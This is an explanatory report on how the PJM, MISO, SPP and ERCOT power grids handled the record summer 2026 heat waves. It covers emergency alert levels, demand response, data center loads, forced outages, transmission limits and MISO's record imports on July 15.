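# The summer 2026 heat waves, data center demand and the US power grids

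## How a power grid gets through a hot afternoon

Heat waves in July and August 2026 pushed demand on several large US power grids to record or near-record levels, while data centers (the buildings full of servers behind internet services and AI models) were using more electricity than ever. PJM, which runs the grid in the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest, had its highest demand ever on July 2, according to preliminary figures. Texas set an hourly record of 91.1 gigawatts on July 22, according to the federal energy statistics agency (EIA, 2026). Grid operators declared energy emergencies. The Energy Secretary used emergency powers under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act to let power plants exceed pollution limits and to authorize the use of data centers' backup generators.

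The public may hear of a "grid emergency" when an operator has only warned power plants about the next day's heat, when it is paying factories to use less power, or when it is cutting off neighborhoods. Only the last is a blackout, and it is rare. PJM used emergency procedures during two spells of extreme heat in July. Hanson (2026), in *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors*, reported no loss of service to PJM's customers in either.

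Power in this report is measured in megawatts (MW) and gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt is 1,000 MW. One megawatt serves about 250 Texas homes during peak demand, according to ERCOT's *2026 Energy Emergency Alert Overview* (2026). A very large data center campus can draw a gigawatt.

### Why the evening can be harder than the afternoon

A power grid stores almost no electricity, although batteries are a growing exception, so generators mostly have to supply as much power as customers use at every moment. The large generators on a grid turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the current, which in North America is normally 60 cycles a second (60 hertz). If customers use more power than the plants supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls far enough, automatic equipment disconnects plants to protect them from damage, the remaining plants have to carry even more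 of the load, and the whole system can collapse. In Texas, the most severe emergency level can begin once the frequency drops below 59.8 hertz, only a third of one percent below normal.

Too much supply is also a problem. The *2026 Summer Reliability Assessment* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes an event in which about 1,500 MW of demand dropped off the eastern grid at once, and frequency and voltage rose too high. Most of the drop came from data centers and similar electronic loads switching to backup generators.

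On a summer day, demand climbs from early morning to late afternoon, mostly because of air conditioning. The peak load is the highest demand in a period. Some published peaks are instantaneous and others are hourly averages, which are slightly lower, so two correct figures for the same afternoon can differ. Operators may also publish an unrestricted peak, which adds back the demand that customers were paid to cut. PJM's July 2 record is an unrestricted peak.

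Heat also reduces supply. Gas and coal plants produce somewhat less in hot air, and equipment that runs at full power for days sometimes breaks. When a plant unexpectedly loses some or all of its output, this is called a forced outage. Every large grid has some forced outages on any given day, and operators plan for a typical amount.

Unlike air conditioners, data centers usually draw nearly as much power at three in the morning as at five in the afternoon, because their servers run around the clock. Cooling the servers takes more power on a hot day, but a data center's demand stays close to flat and continues after sunset. Some data centers and many cryptocurrency mines in Texas cut their use when power is scarce or expensive, and NERC lowered its Texas demand forecast for 2026 partly for that reason.

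Sunset matters because solar output falls away. An operator can't call for more sun or wind, so it watches net load, which is the demand left for other sources to supply after subtracting wind and solar output. A hypothetical grid might have 9,000 MW of working gas, coal and nuclear plants, plus some wind and solar.

| Hour | Demand (MW) | Solar (MW) | Wind (MW) | Net load (MW) | Spare capacity (MW) |
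|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pm | 10,000 | 3,000 | 500 | 6,500 | 2,500 |
| 7 pm | 9,700 | 1,200 | 500 | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| 9 pm | 9,200 | 0 | 500 | 8,700 | 300 |

Demand peaks at 5 pm, when the grid has plenty of power to spare. Suppose the operator must hold 600 MW of operating reserves, meaning spare generation ready to cover a sudden plant failure or a bad forecast. It has more than four times the required amount at 5 pm but only half the required amount at 9 pm, even though demand is then 800 MW below the peak.

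The operator can restore its reserves through demand response, in which customers accept payment in advance for agreeing to cut their use when the operator asks. If factories and office buildings cut demand at 9 pm by 400 MW, spare capacity rises from 300 MW back to 700 MW. Adding a 500 MW data center to the same grid would turn the original 300 MW of spare capacity into a 200 MW shortfall, because the data center's draw hardly changes between 5 pm and 9 pm. Demand response would then leave the operator with only 200 MW to spare. It could still serve everyone as long as no large equipment failed.

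Texas is the real grid most like this. Solar supplied about 29 GW, or 32%, of its record July demand at 6 pm, according to EIA, but there is almost no solar by 9 pm in late July. NERC therefore rated the hour ending at 9 pm as the riskiest in Texas. It put the chance of an energy emergency in that hour on the expected August peak day at 0.43%, down from 3.1% in the previous year's assessment. The risk fell because of batteries, which can charge on midday solar power and discharge in the evening. Texas added 8,780 MW of them in 2025 and another 2,677 MW by March 2026.

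PJM counts so little solar toward its summer capacity (under 5 GW out of 180 GW) that its riskiest hour is still the hour of highest demand. In the central states, the concern is that wind power can drop during the same hot, still weather that increases air conditioning use.

### Four grids

PJM covers all or parts of 13 states and the District of Columbia, from New Jersey west to Illinois and south to North Carolina, and serves about 67 million people. MISO, the Midcontinent Independent System Operator, is mostly west of PJM, in the Midwest and part of the South, and has about 42 million customers by NERC's count. SPP, the Southwest Power Pool, is farther west and, despite its name, stretches from Montana and North Dakota down to Oklahoma, New Mexico and part of Texas. More than 18 million people live in its territory. ERCOT, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, covers most of Texas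 and serves more than 26 million customers.

These grid operators balance supply and demand across their regions, but they don't own the wires that run to people's homes. If blackouts become necessary, the operator tells local utilities how many megawatts to cut, and the utilities choose which circuits to switch off.

PJM, MISO and most of SPP belong to one synchronized network that spans the eastern half of the continent, and they trade power constantly. This helps a great deal when a heat wave covers one of them, but much less when it covers all three. ERCOT is nearly isolated from other grids and can import only up to 1,220 MW from them in an emergency, a little over 1% of its peak demand.

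### From a hot weather alert to rolling blackouts

NERC defines three Energy Emergency Alerts, or EEAs, so that operators use the same words when they call one another for help. Each operator has its own set of steps below and between the three levels. In outline they go like this:

| Stage | Power plants and grid crews | Customers paid to cut demand | Households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot weather alerts and advisories | Extra staff, equipment checks, postponed maintenance | Nothing yet | Nothing |
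| EEA 1: all available resources committed | Every available plant running or ready to run | Notice of a possible call | Usually nothing |
| EEA 2: emergency measures short of cutting customers off | Emergency output, emergency purchases from neighbors | Cuts in demand | Possibly an appeal to save power, or slightly lower voltage |
| EEA 3: cuts to customers imminent or under way | All of the above | Cuts continue | Rotating outages for some, if the operator orders them |

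The lowest alert levels are routine. PJM issues a Hot Weather Alert when it expects temperatures of about 90°F, or 93°F in its southern zone, so that plant and transmission crews can prepare. The American Public Power Association's *PJM Issues Hot Weather Alerts* reported one in May and noted that it required no action from customers. PJM does not regard most of its emergency procedures as public emergencies. SPP's advisories also count as normal operations, according to its *Current Grid Conditions* (2026). The Texas equivalent is a Weather Watch, which ERCOT issues three to five days ahead when it still expects supply to be sufficient (ERCOT, 2025).

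At EEA 1 the operator has committed all its available resources and is worried about keeping its reserves. Plant owners put off repairs and bring idle units online. Nothing changes for households, though in Texas ERCOT may ask the public to save power before it declares any EEA. Its first request is a Voluntary Conservation Notice. In a Conservation Appeal, the stronger request, it also asks government offices to cut back.

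EEA 2 means that the operator can no longer meet its expected needs by ordinary means, though it still holds its minimum reserves. At this stage, the operator normally calls on customers who are paid to cut their demand and appeals to the public to use less power. PJM can also order a 5% voltage reduction on local lines, which saves an estimated 1,700 to 2,000 MW without most people noticing. Before it resorts to rotating outages, PJM can now also direct large loads, meaning single customers with very high demand such as data centers, to run on their own backup generators.

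A grid operator declares EEA 3 when it can no longer hold its minimum reserves and has begun to cut off ordinary customers or may be about to. An EEA 3 can therefore start and end without anyone losing power. The industry calls these cuts load shedding, and the public calls them rolling blackouts. Utilities switch off one group of customers for a while, restore them, and move on to the next, to keep the whole grid from collapsing. ERCOT has ordered load shedding four times, in December 1989, April 2006, February 2011 and February 2021, and never in summer. The February 2021 cut, at 20,000 MW, was by far the largest.

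The NERC emergency standard, quoted in the Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), allows operators to go straight to whatever alert level the situation requires. But before requesting a level 3 Energy Emergency Alert (EEA 3), an operator must have all available generation online and must have called on its demand response.

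The shared vocabulary also hides real differences, and anyone comparing the summer's alerts across regions should be wary of them. In PJM an EEA 1 can be a forecast. PJM's *Maximum Generation Emergency/Load Management Alert* (2026) went out at 3:26 pm on July 14 and covered the whole of July 15. In Texas the same label would mean that operating reserves had already fallen below 2,500 MW with no recovery in sight for half an hour. (The Texas triggers for levels 2 and 3 are 2,000 MW and 1,500 MW.)

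MISO has to declare an emergency before it can use most of its demand response. MISO's *Operating Procedures* (2022) puts the resources available only through emergency steps at more than 9,000 MW, roughly the output of nine large nuclear reactors. A MISO declaration is therefore partly an administrative step, and an operator with such a rule will declare emergencies in conditions that another would handle by calling on customers it pays to cut their use. PJM classes 97% of its demand response as "pre-emergency", so it can use that share without declaring an emergency.

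If a line or transformer is about to overload, an operator may have a utility cut power to customers in that area, even when the region as a whole has power to spare. PJM's most common emergency message is a warning that this may happen, and PJM says customers rarely lose power after such a warning.

### What the forecasts said before the summer

Planners use two demand forecasts, which ReliabilityFirst's *Summer Reliability Assessment* (2026) gives for PJM and MISO. Demand is as likely to be above the 50/50 forecast as below it. The 90/10 forecast is for a much hotter summer, and demand has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding it. Planners compare each forecast with the supply they expect to have and express the surplus as a percentage of demand, called the reserve margin.

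On the 50/50 forecast the summer looked fine everywhere. In May NERC found adequate resources for normal peak conditions in every region it covers. Since the previous summer the continent had gained more than 58 GW of available capacity, mostly solar and batteries, against 11 GW of growth in forecast peak demand. The extreme case was another matter:

| Grid | Expected reserve margin | With typical outages | With extreme demand and outages |
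|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | 26.2% | 16.1% | 3.8% |
| MISO | 31.1% | 21.6% | 3.8% |
| SPP | 26.8% | 21.4% | 3.8% |
| ERCOT | 67.9% | 60.2% | 20.4% |

Three of the four happen to have the same figure. On a grid with 160 GW of demand, 3.8% is about 6 GW, and the operator still has to take its operating reserves out of that. NERC nonetheless rated the overall risk in PJM, MISO and SPP as normal, and listed New England, Saskatchewan, the Northwest and far west Texas as areas of concern. The *Summer 2026 Assessment* (2026), by staff at FERC, the federal energy regulator, largely agreed, identifying New England, western Texas and the Northwest as possible trouble spots under extreme conditions. The Midwest Reliability Organization's regional assessment, reprinted in the North Dakota Transmission Authority's *Resilience of the Electric Grid in North Dakota* (2026), warned more specifically that SPP's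 margins were tightening and that a long hot spell with little wind could leave the region short of energy.

The Texas margin looks enormous partly because NERC used a low demand figure. NERC had cut its forecast of net peak demand in ERCOT by 3.7 GW, or 4.6%, which implies a new figure of around 77 GW. ERCOT's own operations staff gave its board a much higher peak forecast, 92,211 MW, in *2026 Summer Weather and Operations Outlook* (Woodfin, 2026). That forecast assumed a hotter summer than 2025 and about 1,725 MW of new large loads between May and September. The record was 85,464 MW, set in 2023. With a 92 GW peak, the resources in NERC's table would leave a margin of roughly 40%, which is still very comfortable at 5 pm but is a poor guide to the margin at 9 pm.

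PJM's outlook was tighter. Its *Summer Outlook 2026* (2026) forecast a peak of about 156.4 GW and about 180.2 GW of generation to meet it, plus about 7.8 GW of demand response from customers who cut their use. Patel (2026), in *Operations Assessment Task Force 2026 Summer Study*, showed that about 12.8 GW of that generation is likely to be out of service on a given summer day and that PJM has promised about 1.5 GW to other grids. The remaining 165.9 GW exceeds the expected peak by 9.5 GW. That margin is a little more than the 7.4 GW of reserves that PJM schedules a day ahead.

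PJM's extreme (90/10) forecast was 169.1 GW, which exceeded its 165.9 GW of supply even before counting reserves and would have broken the 2006 record of 165,563 MW. At that level, PJM expected to call on about 6.7 GW of demand response, enough to serve everyone and keep 3.5 GW of fast-acting reserves. It would still have been 2.8 GW short of the full day-ahead requirement, even if every customer paid to cut their use had responded. There was good reason to take this case seriously, because PJM's demand had passed 160 GW in June 2025, above the extreme forecast for that summer.

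Patel also calculated what would happen on a worse afternoon, with the same heat, no wind, weak sun and the largest plausible failure of gas supply to power plants. PJM would use all its demand response and still be 7.5 GW short of what it needed to serve its customers and keep its fast reserves. The plan was then to run plants at emergency output and buy emergency power from neighboring grids, "if available".

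## PJM's record demand on July 2

On July 2, PJM's customers would have used an estimated 168,158 MW if PJM hadn't paid some of them to cut back. That was within 1 GW of the extreme (90/10) forecast for the summer, about 169,100 MW. PJM got through the evening without cutting anyone off, but it had to declare a level 2 Energy Emergency Alert (EEA 2) and call on every power plant it could get. It also warned that data centers and other large loads might soon have to run on their own generators.

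### The heat wave builds

Hot air settled over Chicago and the western part of PJM's territory on June 29 and 30, then spread east. The heat was worst from July 1 to July 3. PJM's dispatch manager Dajewski (2026) reported in *June Hot Weather Operations* that the average temperature across PJM, with each city weighted by its share of demand, reached a record 97°F on July 2. Philadelphia reached 102°F and stayed at or above 83°F through one night, so buildings there were still warm when the next day's heat began.

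On June 26, PJM first forecast demand of more than 160 GW for July 2, according to *By The Thermostat's Red Glare*, an analysis by Grid Status, a company that tracks grid data. By July 1 the forecast was 166,304 MW, according to ABC News' *'Stretched to the limit'* (2026). That was about 1% below PJM's later estimate of what customers would have used. PJM's average forecast error at the peak hour in July was 1.77%, according to Smoker and Kimmel's *System Operations Report* (2026).

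PJM began preparing on June 25 by recalling power plants from maintenance. Owners had until just after midnight on June 29 to finish the work, and PJM would count any plant still under repair after that as a forced outage. Some of the outages counted that week may therefore have been unfinished repairs rather than breakdowns.

On June 29 PJM asked the Energy Department for authority to use large customers' backup generators. The next day the Energy Secretary issued section 202(c) orders granting that authority and temporarily waiving pollution limits for power plants. PJM itself issued the Energy Emergency Alerts (EEAs), although ABC News attributed one to the Secretary. PJM issued an EEA 1 on June 30 for all of July 1, and on each of the next two afternoons it issued another for the following day.

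On July 1, demand reached 161.6 GW, slightly more than on the busiest day of 2025, but PJM didn't call on any demand response.

### July 2, hour by hour

PJM sorts its demand response by how much notice customers need: two hours, one hour or 30 minutes. It also has a small emergency class for customers who reduce their use of the grid by starting their own generators, which their permits allow only after PJM has declared an EEA 2. All other customers are in the pre-emergency class.

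PJM (2026) logged the time of each step it took on July 2. *Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3* (Baker, 2026) gives the times when customers had to start cutting their electricity use.

| Time | What happened | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 11:30 am | PJM calls customers who need two hours' notice, to cut use from 1:30 pm | All of PJM |
| 12:30 pm | PJM calls customers who need one hour's notice, also for 1:30 pm | All of PJM |
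| 3:45 pm | PJM calls customers who need 30 minutes' notice, for 4:15 pm | Eastern zones |
| 4:45 pm | The same call, for 5:15 pm | Western zones |
| 4:49 pm | PJM orders measures to support voltage on its high-voltage lines | All of PJM |
| 5:00 pm | PJM declares EEA 2 and calls the emergency class, to start at 5:30, 6:00 or 7:00 pm depending on notice | All of PJM |
| 5:18 pm | PJM orders plants to emergency output | Mid-Atlantic and Dominion |
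| 5:32 pm | PJM warns that large loads may have to switch to backup generation | Mid-Atlantic and Dominion |
| 5:36 pm | PJM orders "Deploy All Resources" | Baltimore, Washington and Dominion |
| 5:55 pm | Metered demand peaks at 162,713 MW | All of PJM |
| 8:20 to 8:50 pm | PJM lifts the warning and the orders issued between 4:49 and 5:36 pm, except the EEA 2 | |
| 9:00 pm | PJM ends the EEA 2 | |
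| 9:30 pm | PJM releases the last demand response customers | |

(Dominion is the utility that serves much of Virginia and a corner of North Carolina.)

Until late afternoon, PJM was carrying out a planned response to a hot day. It had made its first call six hours before the peak, and customers with the longest and middle notice periods started cutting their power use at 1:30 pm. But around 5 pm "some generators tripped offline", according to a PJM statement that Micek (2026) quoted at S&P Global, and PJM turned to its emergency procedures. It took six steps between 4:45 and 5:36 pm.

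The EEA 2 probably freed up very little power by itself. PJM classes 97% of its demand response as pre-emergency, and it had already called all of that. If the emergency class made up the other 3% of the roughly 6,100 MW PJM called that day, it came to about 200 MW. Some customers in that class weren't due to start their generators until 7 pm, an hour after demand peaked.

"Deploy All Resources" was more drastic, though it covered only three utilities' territories: Baltimore Gas and Electric, Pepco (which serves Washington and its Maryland suburbs) and Dominion. Plant owners there had to run every working unit at its emergency maximum and start every idle one as soon as possible. Demand response customers had to cut their use as soon as they were called. PJM also told utilities to consider asking the public to save electricity.

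The backup generation warning, issued four minutes earlier, was notice to utilities and large customers that PJM might give a further order. That order would have required data centers and other large loads to be ready to switch to their own generators within 15 minutes. PJM did not give the order on July 2 or on any other day up to mid-October, according to *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality* by Souder (2026), who runs PJM's system operations.

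### July 3 and the holiday weekend

Friday, July 3 was the observed Independence Day holiday. Chicago had cooled to 86°F, but Washington and Philadelphia both reached 102°F. In Dajewski's table of daily peaks, which seems to add demand response back in, the peak fell from 168.3 GW to 159.4 GW.

PJM nonetheless declared an EEA 2 at 2 pm, three hours earlier than the day before, and kept it in place for almost seven hours. It had started calling on pre-emergency demand response customers at 11 am. The purpose was to build up reserves for the evening peak, according to the American Public Power Association. The EEA 2 lasted longer than the previous day's even though demand was lower, and it was largely a precaution. Demand response providers expected to deliver about 5,037 MW, roughly 1,000 MW less than on July 2. That may be partly because businesses closed for the holiday were already using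 less electricity and had less to cut.

The local trouble in the east continued. At 5:03 pm PJM ordered plants in the Baltimore, Pepco and Dominion areas to raise output to emergency levels, and at 5:22 pm it repeated its backup generation warning, this time for Dominion alone. It lifted both the order and the warning at 7:50 pm.

PJM prepared to call on customers in the same three areas again on July 4 but didn't need to. Thunderstorms, some with damaging winds and flooding, brought cooler air over the weekend, and demand was lower than forecast. Dajewski attributed this to errors in the temperature forecast and to the holiday, and also raised the possibility of "saturation", which presumably means that demand rises more slowly with temperature once nearly every air conditioner is running at full power.

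### Why PJM quotes two peaks

PJM has two demand figures for July 2, and only the larger is a record. That figure, 168,158 MW, is the unrestricted peak, an estimate of what customers would have used between 5 and 6 pm without demand response. The smaller figure, 162,713 MW, is an instantaneous reading of what the grid supplied at 5:55 pm, after demand response had lowered demand.

The old record of 165,563 MW dates from August 2, 2006. It is an average over one hour, according to DiGangi (2026), in *PJM anticipates new peak demand record as heat wave tests power grid*. The unrestricted peak is 2,595 MW above that record, and the metered peak is 2,850 MW below it. E&E News' *Extreme heat pushed electricity demand to near record levels* called the metered peak the second-highest level PJM had ever recorded, but a ranking that PJM published before the summer includes a 2011 peak of 163,853 MW,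 which would make the metered peak the third-highest.

The metered and unrestricted peaks for July 2 differ by 5,445 MW, which is 668 MW less than the 6,113 MW of demand response that PJM estimated for that day. This is partly because the metered peak is an instantaneous reading, while the unrestricted peak is for a whole hour. With the highest hourly average instead, which Grid Status put at 162.5 GW, the difference is nearly 5,700 MW.

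The remaining few hundred megawatts probably come from the 6,113 MW figure. It is the total reduction that demand response providers (the companies that sign up customers and manage their cuts) told PJM to expect, averaged from 10 am to 10 pm, not a measurement of the peak hour. It also includes customers who weren't due to start cutting until 6 or 7 pm.

The providers' numbers may be too high. After the summer of 2025, PJM (2025) found that customers had cut their use by less than the providers had told it to expect. If the same happened on July 2, the true unrestricted peak was lower than 168,158 MW.

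Only a very large shortfall would erase the record, though. Starting from Grid Status's hourly figure of 162.5 GW, the unrestricted peak would pass the 2006 level if customers cut about 3,100 MW, roughly half of what the providers expected.

PJM's calculation also leaves out cuts that customers made without being ordered to, so it understates what demand would have been with no cuts at all. Large industrial customers have a reason to cut back on days that look likely to be among the year's five highest peaks, because some of their charges depend on how much they use during those peaks. Grid Status found signs of this in American Electric Power's territory, which includes much of Ohio's heavy industry. Demand there rose by only 318 MW, or 1%, over the afternoon, compared with 1,784 MW, or 7%, in Dominion's territory.

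Customers' meters should settle the question, and providers had until September 14 to submit data on how well customers had complied. But on October 15 Souder still called the record preliminary and put it at "approximately 168,000 MW".

### More plants out of service than usual

At the July 2 peak, power plants with 18,363 MW of capacity were out of service, about 5,600 MW more than PJM's seasonal norm of about 12,800 MW. That norm is the average for the ten highest-demand summer days of the previous three years. Outages had risen by about 3,500 MW from 14,856 MW at the previous day's peak, and they later reached 19,395 MW, or 10.6% of capacity.

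PJM entered the summer with about 180,200 MW of generation. Subtracting the actual outages leaves roughly 161,800 MW, which is 6,300 MW less than customers would have used without demand response. With a normal level of outages, the shortfall would have been less than 1,000 MW, so most of the demand response PJM used that evening made up for plants that would have been running on an ordinary hot day.

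Dajewski divided the outages into equipment failures, the effect of hot air, limits on emissions, and other or unknown causes. Some plants had reached the limits in their pollution permits or were about to, and Dajewski complained, among other things, about how owners notified PJM of those limits. With help from the federal waiver, about 3,250 MW of generation ran beyond its permits during the heat wave. On July 2 and 3, Baker recorded no "PAI events", which are periods in which PJM penalizes plants and customers that fail to deliver what they were paid to provide.

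The calculation above leaves out the extra power PJM got from wind and solar, which were producing about 13,700 MW at 5:55 pm. PJM counts less than 5,000 MW of solar toward its summer capacity, so a good part of this output was beyond what it counts on, and it helped PJM keep reserves above demand.

Net load was 148,990 MW when demand peaked, but it kept rising as solar output faded and reached 153,498 MW later in the evening. PJM's other plants and its imports then had to supply about 4,500 MW more than they had when demand peaked. This helps explain why PJM kept most of its emergency measures in force until after 8 pm.

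Coal and gas plants supplied most of the extra electricity during the heat wave. EPRINC, an energy research group, found that coal output in PJM rose from 14.3 GW the week before to 24.2 GW, and gas output rose from 43.6 GW to 55.0 GW.

### Getting power into Maryland and Virginia

PJM also had trouble moving power to Baltimore, Washington and Virginia, which helps explain why it singled them out rather than the whole region. On July 2 and 3 the hottest weather was shifting toward the coast, while much of the spare generation was farther west, and the lines between could carry only a limited amount of power.

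The most important limit was on voltage. When long lines carry a lot of power, the voltage sags at the receiving end, and beyond a certain point it can collapse and black out the area. PJM therefore caps the total flow over certain groups of lines. One group, AP South, carries power from the west toward Maryland and Virginia, and it reached its cap on the evening of July 2 and again on July 3. At that point, more generation or less demand in Virginia would have helped the state, but more generation in Ohio or Illinois would have done little. So PJM wanted every local plant at full output and every local data center ready to disconnect from the grid.

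PJM also issued 28 warnings on July 2 that a line or transformer would overload if another piece of equipment failed. Fourteen were for Dominion's territory, and in all 14 PJM noted that it had no way left to relieve the overload by adjusting power plants or rerouting power. If the other equipment had failed, the remedy would have been to cut off nearby customers.

Several of these warnings concerned equipment that feeds Data Center Alley, the part of Northern Virginia with the largest concentration of data centers in the world. The equipment included the Morrisville–Loudoun line and a transformer at Pleasant View. A warning PJM had issued the day before for a transformer at Goose Creek was still in effect. Grid Status listed all three among the worst bottlenecks in PJM during the heat wave and found that they pushed power prices near the data centers well above those in the rest of Dominion's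 territory. The Delmarva Peninsula, east of the Chesapeake Bay, had similar bottlenecks even though it has few data centers. It has limited generation of its own and limited transmission capacity to bring in power from the rest of PJM.

PJM kept more power for its own region by cancelling exports. Over the heat wave it cut about 22,500 megawatt-hours of non-firm exports, which buyers know PJM can cancel, and about 4,000 of firm exports, for which buyers had paid for guaranteed transmission. (A megawatt-hour is one megawatt supplied for one hour.) As a result, PJM, which normally exports power, became a net importer for parts of July 3 and 4, according to Hanson.

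PJM also cancelled about 12,200 megawatt-hours of imports to protect overloaded lines, presumably because power from the west would have flowed over those lines.

### How close PJM came to blackouts

None of PJM's customers lost power for lack of supply. PJM could still have taken two major steps before resorting to rolling blackouts: ordering large loads onto backup generation and reducing voltage on local lines.

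The Ohio Manufacturers' Association argues in *The Grid Worked, PJM's Excuses Did Not* (2026) that the danger was exaggerated. It put PJM's operating reserves at about 6,500 MW above the requirement during the hottest hours of July 2, and at 55% above it at the tightest point. The association's members pay PJM's capacity prices, so they have an interest in showing that power is plentiful. Still, PJM's log is consistent with comfortable reserves across the whole region. When a grid suddenly loses a large plant, its operator can order the units holding its fastest reserves to raise their output within minutes. PJM did this twice in July, on the 21st and 22nd, but not on July 2 or 3.

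But the association's figure describes PJM after customers had already cut their use. Without the roughly 6,100 MW of cuts that providers expected to deliver, the surplus in those hours would have been about 400 MW. A regional total also doesn't show whether the reserves could reach Virginia. Dajewski, who told PJM's members that PJM had used every available generator on July 2, called its capacity position "an area of concern". On this evidence, the region as a whole was still some way from rolling blackouts, but only because demand response was available and mostly worked. The margin was much thinner around Washington and in Northern Virginia, where the failure of one important line could have forced PJM to cut off some customers.

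### New York and New England

New York and New England each peaked within about 500 MW of their all-time highs on July 2, after Grid Status added back the demand met by rooftop solar. New York's grid operator declared an energy watch because its reserves were declining, but said it had enough power to meet forecast demand, according to S&P Global. Both regions asked consumers to save electricity. The Champlain Hudson Power Express, a new 1,250 MW line from Quebec to New York City, was out of service on July 1 but reached full output by about 3 pm on July 2. New England burned about a third less oil for power than in the June 2025 heat wave, partly because of new offshore wind farms. E&E News reported local outages in New York, Michigan and Wisconsin during the heat wave, and Grid Status attributed those in southern Michigan to storms. At 9:45 pm on July 2, 15 minutes after releasing its last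 demand response customers, PJM was sending 136 MW of emergency power to New York, which had just lost 816 MW of generation at Oswego.

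## The mid-July heat wave in the Midwest and PJM

Less than two weeks after PJM's record, a second heat wave spread from the Midwest to the Atlantic coast. From July 14 to 17, MISO, PJM's neighbor to the west, was under more strain than PJM. MISO declared a level 2 Energy Emergency Alert (EEA 2) on July 15 and needed record imports that evening. PJM had nearly as many power plants out of service as on July 2, but its demand was about 9 GW lower. PJM stayed at EEA 1, did not call on demand response and sent MISO about 6 GW.

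### MISO's emergency on July 15

MISO calls EEA 1, 2 and 3 Steps 1, 2 and 3 of a Maximum Generation Event, according to its *Missouri Public Service Commission Quarterly Update* (2026). On the morning of July 15, it announced Step 1 for 2 pm to 11 pm Central time in its North and Central regions, which cover all of its territory outside the South region. In the notice, reposted in NMPP Energy's *[MISO] Updated* (2026), MISO attributed the event to forced outages, above-normal temperatures and higher demand than it had forecast.

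MISO then moved to Step 2. The city of Columbia, Missouri, told residents that an EEA 2 would be in force from 4 to 8 pm and urged them to use less power (Shiner, 2026, *Columbia urges residents to use less power after ‘Energy Emergency Alert’ issued*). Minnesota's electric cooperatives suggested turning thermostats up a few degrees and running large appliances later (MREA, 2026, *Minnesota co-ops encourage conservation as MISO issues grid alert*).

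MISO was short of supply this time, although its declarations can be partly administrative. *Heat Event Prompts Emergency Alerts* (2026), by the power market analysis company Energy GPS, also reported the move to Step 2 and called the evening ramp one of the tightest of the summer so far.

Demand alone doesn't explain the emergency. MISO's demand peaked at about 120 GW, a little below the previous summer's peak of 121 GW and well below its record of 127.1 GW. (The record was set in July 2011, according to an earlier Reuters story on ThePrint. S&P Global's date of July 2022 appears to be a mistake.) Energy GPS described the 120 GW as approaching the level of the early July heat wave, so MISO had probably served slightly more demand two weeks earlier.

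Meeting demand was harder in the evening. MISO's solar plants were producing about 16 GW when demand peaked, but that output fell as the sun set. Wind averaged less than 4 GW during some evening hours, and net load passed 109 GW. If wind was already down to about 4 GW when demand peaked, net load was only about 100 GW then, and MISO needed roughly another 9 GW from other sources in the evening, even though demand had fallen.

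Heat may also have reduced output from some nuclear plants. Four Midwestern reactors, two in MISO and two in PJM, were running below full power the next morning, according to *MISO Shows Value of Interregional Transmission with Record Imports during Heat Wave* (Goggin, 2026). Goggin suggested that the cause might be limits on cooling water, since reactors have to cut output when the river or lake water they use gets too warm.

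### Record imports after sunset

MISO's net imports averaged 17,149 MW between 8 and 9 pm Central time and reached 17,873 MW for five minutes at about 8:25 pm. The previous record, from a severe cold spell in January 2019, was more than 4,300 MW lower. Goggin found that imports rose and fell with net load through the day. If imports and net load peaked at about the same time, imports met about 16% of MISO's net load, leaving roughly 92 GW for MISO's own plants and demand response.

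About a third of the imported power came from PJM. Hanson reported that PJM was able to send MISO a steady 6 GW during this heat wave. In early July, PJM had cut exports to MISO and others to protect its own supply, and during its record hour on July 2 it was importing a total of around 900 MW from MISO, New York and two systems in Kentucky and Tennessee.

Most imports depend on prices. When power costs more in MISO than in PJM, traders buy it in PJM and sell it in MISO until the prices even out, the lines between the two grids are full, or an operator cancels the sales. MISO's day-ahead price for the peak evening hour exceeded $800 per megawatt-hour that week, so traders had a strong reason to send power there.

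An emergency can weaken this incentive. If MISO brought in emergency supplies at ordinary prices, the market price could fall just when power was scarcest, and traders would send their power elsewhere. MISO therefore sets a minimum price for emergency supplies, as it did on July 15. Potomac Economics, the independent monitor of MISO's market, judged this kind of pricing critical to keeping imports during a heat wave in June 2025 (*IMM Quarterly Report Summer 2025*, 2025). With this pricing in effect, final prices then were 2.5 times what MISO had first calculated.

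Neighboring grids have power to sell partly because they don't all peak at the same time. Suppose two grids each have just enough plants to meet their own peak demand of 100 GW, but need only 94 GW when the other peaks. Each can then send the other 6 GW during the other's peak. If both peak at the same hour, neither can send any power without extra plants.

On July 15 PJM's demand peaked between 5 and 6 pm Eastern time, more than three hours before MISO's imports peaked at almost 9:30 pm Eastern. That gap overstates PJM's advantage, because PJM had lost its own solar output by the time MISO's imports peaked, and on July 2 PJM's net load had kept rising well after its demand peaked. But the sun sets about an hour earlier on the Atlantic coast than in Missouri, so PJM got through the steepest part of its solar decline before MISO did.

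A heat dome, an area of high pressure that traps hot air for days, can erase these differences by covering several grids at once. Heat domes are usually larger than severe cold spells, as Goggin acknowledged while arguing for more transmission between regions. On June 24, 2025, seven other grid areas were at EEA 1, and MISO issued a warning so that it could cancel non-firm exports. When every operator cancels such exports to protect its own customers, the imports each was hoping for disappear.

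MISO's own emergency capacity had been unreliable the previous summer. On June 23, 2025, MISO called on 565 MW of it in the Midwest, and only 45% performed, according to Potomac Economics. More than 4 GW of generation in MISO's South region couldn't reach the Midwest because of a limit on how much power could flow north.

PJM was also hot during the July 2026 imports, so Goggin's explanation that neighboring regions had milder weather doesn't describe it very well. Philadelphia reached 97°F during this heat wave, with a heat index (which accounts for humidity) of 109°F, and PJM was under an EEA 1 of its own. PJM could spare the power because it was less hot than on July 2, when its demand was about 9 GW higher than on July 15. That difference is larger than the 6 GW it sent to MISO. If both grids' worst days had coincided, MISO would probably have had to replace most or all of that 6 GW from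 somewhere else.

### Why PJM stayed at EEA 1

PJM issued a Hot Weather Alert on July 11 for July 14 to 17. On the afternoon of July 14 it issued an EEA 1 for the next day, and on July 15 another for July 16. It also warned of low voltages on both days. PJM logged none of the stronger measures it had taken on July 2, which included calls on demand response, orders for emergency output and a warning that data centers might have to switch to backup generators.

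PJM could still export because these alerts were forecasts. By MISO's definition, a grid at EEA 1 has already cut its non-firm exports, except those it can recall when it needs reserves. Anyone who applied that definition to the alerts would have expected PJM to have little power to export.

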